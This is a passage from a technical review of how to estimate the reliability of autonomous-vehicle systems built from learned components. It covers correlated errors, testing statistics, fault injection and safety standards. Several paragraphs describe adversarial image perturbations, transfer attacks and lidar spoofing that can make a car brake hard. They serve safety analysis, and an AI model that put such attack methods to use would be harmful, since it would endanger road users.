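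Most of these details come from investigators Cruise hired, and Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors. The investigators' findings of fault with Cruise are therefore more convincing than their conclusion that the car could not have foreseen the accident.

The NTSB's 2026 investigation covered two Ford Mach-E crashes. In the Philadelphia crash, the car sensed the stopped vehicle so late that changing only the cruise control's rule about stationary vehicles would have allowed at most 0.4 seconds of braking. Earlier detection alone would not have made the cruise control slow the car, although the separate emergency braking system might have reacted. Correcting either component alone might therefore not have prevented the crash, but an attentive driver could have made up for both errors.

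### Changed and chosen inputs

The correlation between components' errors depends on the inputs as well as on the components, so a new environment can change it. In the earlier example, heavy rain occurred in 1 case in 100, and the errors added up to more than 10 m in 0.22 per cent of cases. If the operator moves the vehicle to a place where heavy rain occurs in 20 cases in 100, that figure rises to 3 per cent, even though the components are the same.

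A new environment can also push every error in the same direction. Suppose the ten errors stay independent but each now averages 0.5 m instead of zero. The sum then averages 5 m and exceeds 10 m in 5.7 per cent of cases, up from 0.08 per cent. Each component's average error has moved by only half a standard deviation, so most of its readings still fall in their usual range.

An attacker can search for inputs that cause a failure instead of waiting for the environment to change. A failure rate of 0.08 per cent is reassuring if inputs arise by chance, but an attacker who can try 3,000 random inputs in private has about a 90 per cent chance of finding one that causes a failure.

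An attacker who knows how each component responds to small changes in its input can cause a much larger total error. Suppose the ten components all receive the same camera image, and each one's error is most sensitive to a different, unrelated pattern of pixel changes. By adding a little of all ten patterns, the attacker can raise every error by 1 m and the sum by 10 m. In an image with a million pixel values, random noise of the same overall strength would typically change the sum by about 1 cm. In tests with random noise, the system would therefore look very robust and the errors would look unrelated, because almost no random change contains all ten patterns at once.

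Williams and Yampolskiy describe an experiment by Uesato and colleagues that shows the same difference in practice. Deliberately chosen disturbances exposed failures in a learned agent that random ones would have been extremely unlikely to reveal.

If the components are sensitive to the same pattern, the attacker needs an even weaker change, about a third as strong in the ten-component example. The attacker may not need access to the system, because an input designed to fool one model often fools another that someone else trained, an effect researchers call transfer. An attacker can therefore build a substitute model, find an input that fools it, and use that input against the real system.

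Ilyas and colleagues, as summarised by Williams and Yampolskiy, offer one explanation for why a change that misleads one image classifier can also mislead others. Classifiers rely partly on features that people cannot see but that help predict the correct label, even in other data sets. Someone can change these features without visibly changing the image. Because the features are useful, separately trained models are likely to learn the same ones, and changing them then misleads all of those models. Special training can make classifiers ignore such features, but it lowers their accuracy on ordinary images.

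A system that uses different kinds of sensor is harder to attack, because changing the pixels in a camera image does not affect a lidar reading. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones. For each attack, it graphs the resulting errors and the conditions under which one error leads to the next. An attack on one sensor does harm only if the false signal outweighs the other sensors' data when the system merges them and the resulting error survives every later stage.

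Later stages can also make an attack easier. For example, an attacker can fire laser pulses at a car's lidar to create a false vehicle ahead. With modern lidars, it is difficult to make the false vehicle appear less than 5 m away, close enough to trigger hard braking directly, but the attacker can instead create a moving one at medium range. Tracking software bridges gaps between detections, so the false vehicle persists even if the attack fails in some frames. The path predictor then projects that it will cross the car's path, and the planner brakes hard. Tracking and prediction exist partly to compensate for random sensor errors, but here they make an intermittent false signal persistent. Zhang and colleagues built these graphs by hand from published attacks and their own expertise, so the graphs show possible routes to a crash but not how likely each is to succeed.

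## How can the reliability of the whole be estimated before deployment?

To estimate how often a hybrid system will fail, a developer starts with a list of what the components share and a limit on how often the system may fail. The developer then runs the components on the same inputs, estimates how often they fail together, tests the assembled system, and repeats these steps whenever a component changes.

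### Mapping what the components share

The map records each component's inputs and outputs and the rule that combines them. In the running example, suppose one detection is enough to trigger braking, so the dangerous event is a double miss.

The map also lists whatever could affect two components at once. For the camera and lidar models, it might include these entries:

| What the two models share | How it could make both miss an obstacle | How to look for it |
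|---|---|---|
| Annotators and labelling rules | Neither model learns to report a load sticking out behind a lorry | Have a second team label a sample under its own rules |
| Recording routes | Neither training set contains fallen ladders | Count the examples of each situation in both sets |
| Estimate of the car's pitch | Both models mistake a low obstacle for road surface | Feed both models a wrong pitch |
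| Clock | Both detections reach the planner too late | Delay the clock signal in a test |
| Weather | Spray blocks both sensors | Drive both sensors behind a lorry on a wet road |

Such a list contains no probabilities, and it leaves out links that nobody knows about, such as a public data set that two suppliers both used. So the developer still has to measure joint failures.

### Dividing up the tolerable error

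For numerical errors, the propagation law can be used in reverse to find how accurate each component must be. Suppose the planner can tolerate a standard deviation of 0.25 m/s² in the required deceleration. At 20 m/s and 40 m from the obstacle, margins of 1 m for distance and 0.5 m/s for speed gave 0.28 m/s² if the errors were independent, which is slightly too much. Halving the distance margin would still leave 0.26 m/s². Reducing only the speed margin, to 0.43 m/s, is enough because speed contributes more of the error. If the two errors might be perfectly aligned, the speed margin has to fall to 0.25 m/s.

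This division holds only at one speed and distance. At 10 m/s and 10 m from the obstacle, the sensitivity to distance is four times as large, and a distance margin above 0.5 m would exceed the limit even if the speed were exact. The developer has to check the budget across the speeds and distances at which the vehicle will operate.

For wrong answers, the developer divides the allowed probability of failure among the ways the system can fail. Suppose the vehicle is allowed to miss braking for at most 2 obstacles in 1,000. Braking fails if both models miss the obstacle or if the planner mishandles a detection. The probability that at least one of these happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent. The developer can therefore allow 0.1 per cent for each.

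### Recording errors on the same inputs

To check the 0.1 per cent, the developer runs both models on the same obstacles and records each output next to the correct answer. The correct answers should come from a source not used to train either model, since a labelling error that both models learned could otherwise be counted as correct.

The developer must also decide what counts as one trial. A camera that processes 10 frames per second and keeps an obstacle in view for 5 seconds produces 50 frames of it, so 10,000 frames may contain only 200 obstacles. Misses tend to persist from frame to frame, so the obstacle is a better unit than the frame. Results for separate obstacles can still be related if the car meets them in the same patch of fog.

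Keeping the full outputs, as well as a record of hits and misses, lets the developer recalculate the results without driving again if a later change to the planner's threshold turns a low-confidence detection into a miss.

### Four estimates of a double miss

Suppose each model misses 1 per cent of obstacles, and a test on 10,000 obstacles finds 8 that both models missed. The developer could estimate the probability of a double miss in four ways:

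| Method | Probability that both miss | What it assumes |
|---|---:|---|
| Independence | 0.01% | One model's miss says nothing about the other's |
| Fréchet bounds | 0% to 1% | Only that the two miss rates are right |
| Beta factor, β = 10% | 0.11% | A tenth of each model's misses have a cause that defeats both |
| Joint test | 0.08% (95% interval 0.035% to 0.16%) | The trials are independent and represent real use |

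The Fréchet bounds are the lowest and highest joint probabilities that two failure rates allow:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ - 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The lower bound applies if the models never miss the same obstacle, and the upper bound if they always do. Narrowing this range requires information about how the models' misses depend on each other. If the upper bound already meets the target, the developer doesn't need a joint test. This would be the case, for example, if the error budget allowed both models to miss the same obstacle 2 per cent of the time.

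Engineers first used the beta-factor model for hardware such as pumps. It splits each component's failures into a share β with a common cause and a remainder that occurs independently:

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 - β)p)²

With p = 1 per cent and β = 10 per cent, this is 0.1 + 0.0081 per cent, or about 0.11 per cent, nearly all of it from the common cause. In the simplest version of the model, a common cause defeats every redundant component, so adding a third or fourth model could never bring the rate below 0.1 per cent. That is too pessimistic if a common difficulty only makes each model more likely to fail, as night did for the two camera models.

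The weak point is the choice of β. The joint test implies a β of about 7 per cent, with a plausible range from about 2.5 to 15 per cent. Without such a test, the developer would have to use a value from other systems, such as pairs of pumps, which may not apply to two learned models.

These estimates lead to different decisions. The independence figure is a tenth of the 0.1 per cent allowed, while the beta-factor figure is slightly above the limit. The joint test gives a rate below the limit, but the top of its interval is above 0.1 per cent. If the rate stayed at 0.08 per cent, the developer would need to test about 100,000 obstacles to bring the top of the interval just below the limit.

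The interval would also be too narrow if the misses came in clusters. If the 8 double misses came from two patches of fog with 4 in each, the test would contain only two independent events, and the interval would widen to roughly 0.01 to 0.29 per cent.

### How many trials are enough?

A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of passing n independent trials is (1 - p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that still has a 5 per cent chance of passing:

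95 per cent upper bound ≈ 3/n

If the errors were independent, double misses would occur on 0.01 per cent of obstacles. To show that the rate is no higher than this, the developer needs about 30,000 representative trials without a double miss, or about 47,000 if one occurs.

A system also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 0.01 per cent passes 30,000 trials only 5 per cent of the time, while one with a rate of 0.001 per cent passes 74 per cent of the time.

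Testing whole vehicles this way quickly becomes impractical. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025), matching the average driver in Germany would require fewer than one accident in 100,000 hours. By the same rule, a developer would need about 300,000 hours of driving without an accident to show this. That would take one car 34 years of non-stop driving, or a fleet of 100 about four months. Some safety-critical systems face much stricter limits. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives a typical requirement of less than one failure in a billion demands, which would take 3 billion failure-free trials to show by testing alone.

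All these figures assume that the tests contain the same mix of situations as real use.

### Combining tests with other evidence

Bayesian inference can reduce the number of trials needed by using what the developer already knows, for example from design reviews or an earlier version of the system. It usually requires the developer to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and these probabilities are hard to justify. Conservative Bayesian inference starts from a more limited claim and assumes the least favourable distribution that fits it.

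Suppose the developer has initial confidence q that the failure rate is at most p₀ and wants to show that it is at most a larger value p₁. In the worst case, all the favourable belief sits exactly at p₀. The rest sits just above p₁, where the system breaks the limit but is still as likely as possible to pass the test. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most p₁ is therefore at least:

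q(1 - p₀)ⁿ/(q(1 - p₀)ⁿ + (1 - q)(1 - p₁)ⁿ)

The table gives the number of failure-free trials needed for 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most 0.01 per cent.

| Initial confidence that the rate is at most 0.001% | Trials needed |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

The method is conservative about everything except q, the developer's initial confidence. A developer who is wrongly 90 per cent confident at the start will stop testing far too early. If that confidence comes from multiplying two miss rates together, the calculation again assumes that the misses are independent.

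Popov and colleagues also cite work by Bishop and colleagues on small-scale launches, where a company starts with a few vehicles and adds more as they drive without serious problems. Bishop and colleagues consider this practice inevitable, because any claim of extremely high reliability has a real chance of being wrong. They use conservative Bayesian inference to limit the risk at each stage.

### Testing where failures are likely

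Importance sampling takes more test cases from situations where failures are common and corrects for the oversampling. In the earlier example of two camera models built to the same brief, 10 per cent of obstacles appeared at night, and both models missed 8.3 obstacles in 10,000, almost all of them at night. A test on an ordinary sample of 10,000 obstacles would estimate this rate with a standard error of about 35 per cent.

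If 9,000 of the 10,000 test obstacles appear at night, the expected number of double misses rises to 75. Night is nine times as common in the test as on the road, so each night failure counts as one ninth of a failure, while each daytime failure counts as nine because daytime is nine times rarer in the test. The estimate stays correct on average, and its standard error falls to about 12 per cent. An ordinary test would need over 80,000 obstacles to be equally precise.

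The improvement depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose low sun also makes both models miss 1 daytime obstacle in 1,000, and nobody has noticed. The ordinary test has 9,000 daytime obstacles, so about 9 double misses would be expected and the problem would almost certainly show up. The test with mostly night obstacles has only 1,000 daytime obstacles, so there is a 37 per cent chance that no such miss would occur in it. A developer should therefore keep a large ordinary sample alongside the targeted one. The correction also requires an accurate estimate of how common each situation is on the road.

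### Inserting errors on purpose

Fault injection shows how the assembled system responds to an error. To estimate how often the system will fail in use, the developer also needs to know how often the error occurs.

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) inserted errors between the perception and control software of a simulated car. The car had to cross a one-way street through gaps between five vehicles that had the right of way. The researchers changed only the information that reached the controller, so the same test could work with other sensors and detection models. They tried 200 combinations of error type, setting, frequency and duration, with about 50 runs of each. They compared 9,661 valid runs with the injection software on and 8,695 with it off.

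With the software on, the odds of a collision were 3.09 times as high, which means that the collision rate rose from about 1 to about 4 per cent. The type of error mattered:

| Injected error | Collision odds relative to no injection |
|---|---:|
| A real vehicle is missing | 5.20 |
| Part of the view is blocked | 4.92 |
| Vehicles' positions are rotated | 2.52 |
| A non-existent vehicle appears | 2.23 |
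| Information arrives late | 1.81 |
| All distances are wrong by the same proportion | 1.46 (not significant) |

Errors of the same type, and even of the same size, had very different effects. Rotating the vehicles' positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds to 7.23 times the baseline, while rotating them to the left made no significant difference. Removing or inventing the first crossing vehicle raised the odds about sixfold, but removing or inventing the third lowered them to about a quarter. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, while 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. These differences probably reflect the layout of this junction, where all the traffic came from the left. A developer therefore can't use the 5.20 as a general measure of sensitivity to missed vehicles.

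The effect was also far from proportional to the injection frequency. Probabilities of 1 and 5 per cent did not change the odds significantly, but 50 per cent raised them to 8.53 times the baseline.

One result suggests a problem with comparing the injected runs to the baseline. The average minimum distance between the car and the nearest crossing vehicle fell from 8.6 m in the baseline to 7.0 m even at an injection probability of 1 per cent. In half the conditions, the software decided once at the start of each run whether to insert the error, so at 1 per cent about 99 runs in 100 should have contained no error. The injected runs may therefore have differed from the baseline in some other way, perhaps in their timing. Comparisons among injected runs, such as left against right rotation, avoid this problem.

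Each run contained only one type of error, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when errors coincide. The 20 settings form 190 pairs, and testing each pair 50 times at one frequency and duration would take 9,500 runs, about as many as the researchers had already done. In the running example, the most important combination would be a double miss, followed by a distance error and a speed error in directions that both delay braking.

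### Separating primary from propagated errors

When a downstream component makes an error, the developer needs to know whether to repair that component or the one before it. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, call an error primary if the component causes it by itself and propagated if a wrong input triggers it. Logs rarely label the two kinds, so Pan and colleagues estimate them from the times at which errors occur:

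error rate at time t = λ + sum of α·exp(-δ(t - tⱼ)) over all earlier upstream errors

Here λ is the constant rate of primary errors, and tⱼ is the time of an upstream error. Each upstream error immediately raises the downstream error rate by α, and the increase then fades at rate δ, so each upstream error causes α/δ downstream errors on average.

In a numerical test, two upstream modules each made 0.2 errors per unit of time, and each error caused an average of 0.3 errors downstream. The downstream module also made 0.5 errors of its own per unit of time. Its total rate was therefore 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and about 19 per cent of its errors came from upstream. A developer who looked only at the total would overestimate how much improving the downstream module could help.

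The method alternates between two steps. It first uses the current rate estimates to calculate the probability that each downstream error is primary. For example, if the primary rate is 0.5 and recent upstream errors add 0.3, the error is primary with probability 0.5/0.8, or 63 per cent. It then uses these probabilities to update the rate estimates. With a record of 5,000 time units, it estimated the primary rate at 0.48 and the average number of propagated errors at 0.29 to 0.30, close to the true values.

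Comparing every downstream error with every earlier upstream one is slow for long records, so Pan and colleagues divided the record into windows and looked for links only within each window. Windows of 50 time units worked about as well as the full calculation. With windows of 10 units, the method missed some links, so it overestimated the primary rate at 0.53 and underestimated propagation at 0.25.

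They also tested the model on a simulated car with a camera detector, a lidar detector and a module that used both to locate objects. They injected detection errors at rates typical of snow, rain and fog. In fog, each detector had an error probability of 60 per cent. They ran seven scenarios of 200 seconds each, with 30 repeats. They fitted each model to the first 180 seconds and predicted the number of errors in the last 20.

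The new model predicted about as well as standard reliability models when the errors continued throughout a run, and clearly better when they came in two bursts. The standard models had no information about upstream errors, so they were unlikely to capture the bursts. The result shows that upstream records are useful, but not that this formula is the best way to use them.

The main limitation for redundant components is the assumption that errors in parallel modules are independent once the weather and other outside conditions are known. If the camera and lidar models have the same gap in their training data, they will miss the same obstacles even in clear weather. The experiment couldn't test this assumption because the researchers chose the error rates for each detector instead of observing how real detectors fail together.

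### Which component limits safety?

Popov and colleagues built a model of a complete vehicle to find out which component's failures contribute most to accidents. Each of the model's eight states specifies whether the car is driving fast or slowly, whether it is at an intersection, and whether it is braking for a hazard. They used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often cars move between these states. They had no measured failure rates for the perception system or the driving policy (the planner together with its safety monitors), so they tried a range of values and calculated the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours.

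| Assumed failures | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perception overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000 at first | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Driving policy fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ | 1.2% | just over 2% |

Popov and colleagues conclude that the driving policy dominates. They describe the difference as two orders of magnitude, but the figures for serious accidents differ by a factor of 12. The two inputs also aren't directly comparable, because one is a probability per hazard and the other is a rate that applies for as long as the hazard lasts.

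When a further set of calculations combined both kinds of failure, the risk of an accident depended almost entirely on how often the policy failed after perception had worked properly. Perception overlooked at most 1 hazard in 10,000, and the policy's failure rate after late detection was at most 10⁻³. Multiplying these gives a rate of roughly 10⁻⁷ at most, which is 1 per cent of the 10⁻⁵ rate after timely detection. If perception overlooked 1 hazard in 100, like each model in the running example, late and timely detection would contribute about equally to the risk.

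The conclusion therefore depends on very reliable perception, and Popov and colleagues say their values for it are likely very optimistic. The calculations also assume that perception always detects an overlooked hazard eventually, after 0.8 seconds on average in fast driving between intersections, and that no accident can happen before then. They therefore leave out cases where both the camera and the lidar model miss an obstacle until the car hits it.

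The model is more convincing as a way to divide a safety budget. With the same perception failure rate in every driving situation, fast driving between intersections produced the most serious accidents, because cars spent more time braking there. A developer could use this result to decide where better detection would help most, then repeat the calculation with measured failure rates.

### What safety standards require

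Safety standards require developers to look for dependent failures but offer limited help in calculating how likely those failures are in learned components. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, requires designers to account for common causes when they estimate the failure rate of redundant hardware. One of its annexes gives a method for choosing β by scoring features such as physical separation and diversity. The method concerns hardware failures, so it gives no β for two models trained on the same labels.

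ISO 26262, which covers electronic systems in road vehicles, requires a dependent failure analysis when a safety argument relies on components being independent. Engineers look for common causes and for cascading failures, where one component's failure makes another fail, and must show that each plausible cause is under control. The analysis is mainly qualitative, so engineers can use it to identify a shared clock as a problem but not to estimate how often both models will miss an obstacle.

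ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while its companion ISO 21448 covers harm caused by a system's limitations when nothing has broken. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both to AI in road vehicles and covers training data, safety analysis and monitoring in use. For the running example, it would make sense to add shared labels, recording routes and pretrained models to the list of possible common causes.

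The National Academies conclude that learned components currently fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because they can't guarantee consistent performance in all the conditions where a system will operate. Formal proofs don't yet work for large neural networks, so developers rely on tests, and some assumptions behind those tests can't be checked before deployment. For example, developers can test whether a model recognises unfamiliar objects only by using objects that someone has thought to include, so its performance on unexpected ones remains unknown.

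To narrow this gap, the National Academies recommend setting a separate accuracy target for each driving scenario and having a separate team collect the test data. Separate targets prevent a low average rate of joint failure from hiding a dangerous situation. The two camera models miss the same obstacle in only 0.08 per cent of all cases, but in 0.8 per cent of cases at night. Separate targets also require more testing. Showing a failure rate below 0.1 per cent in each of 50 scenarios would take 3,000 failure-free trials per scenario, or 150,000 in total.

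The National Academies also suggest that several teams write the requirements independently, and treat good agreement among them as a sign that the requirements are valid. Disagreement would expose problems, but agreement is weaker evidence, because teams with the same training may all forget the same situation.

### Can developers assure each component separately?

Testing components separately lets a supplier start before the rest of the vehicle exists, and a failed test shows which part needs work. A single component's errors are also easier to measure than shared errors because they are more common. In the joint test, each model missed about 100 obstacles, enough to estimate its miss rate to within about 20 per cent. Both models missed the same obstacle only 8 times, so the upper end of the interval for the double-miss rate was more than four times the lower end.

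Component results also help developers predict how a system will perform in conditions it hasn't yet operated in. Popov and colleagues see this as the main value of their model, along with dividing a failure budget among subsystems. But they acknowledge that once a fleet has driven enough for its accident rate to be estimated directly, that estimate would be more precise than a calculation from component data.

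The main argument against relying on separate tests is that a system can fail even when every component meets its requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby say that complex systems often fail this way, through unexpected interactions. They cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in which an automatic control system called MCAS played a part, and the explosion of the Ariane 5 rocket. They also warn against defining the system too narrowly. An analysis of a vehicle that leaves out the driver, for example, would miss the risk that people stop watching the road.

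Bloomfield and Rushby also doubt that developers can currently understand a learned component well enough to guarantee very high reliability. They prefer to trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler "guards", some of which engineers can verify by conventional methods. For example, a guard could apply the brakes whenever a learned planner's path would bring the car too close to an obstacle, so that the overall safety claim would depend less on the planner.

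This works well for a planner but is harder for perception, because the guard needs the obstacle's location and may need a learned model to get it. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this difficulty and conclude that developers need both guards and better assurance of the AI components.

A guard can also fail on the same inputs as the component it protects. In the joint test, the lidar model missed about 8 per cent of the obstacles that the camera model had missed, compared with 1 per cent of all obstacles. Component tests can therefore guide the design, but the final safety claim needs joint tests and tests of the assembled vehicle.

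### After a component changes

Improving one component may not reduce the system's main weakness, the errors that its components share. Suppose a new camera model misses 50 in 10,000 obstacles instead of 100. If the lidar model still missed 8 per cent of the obstacles that the camera model missed, the number missed by both would fall from 8 to 4. But if the camera model improved only on obstacles that the lidar model already detected, the number would stay at 8. It could even rise if the new camera model had learned from the lidar model's outputs.

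The developers should therefore run the new camera model and the existing lidar model on the same obstacles again, which is fairly easy with recorded sensor data. If they used the old recordings to find and fix faults, they also need new recordings, because the new model may have improved mainly on the faults that the old ones revealed.

Recordings aren't enough to test the planner, because its braking changes what the sensors measure next. The planner may also be tuned to the old model's errors. If the old camera model usually reported distances 0.5 m too short and the developers adjusted the braking threshold to compensate, a new model without that bias would make the car brake 0.5 m too late. The developers therefore have to test the whole loop again, in simulation and then on the road.
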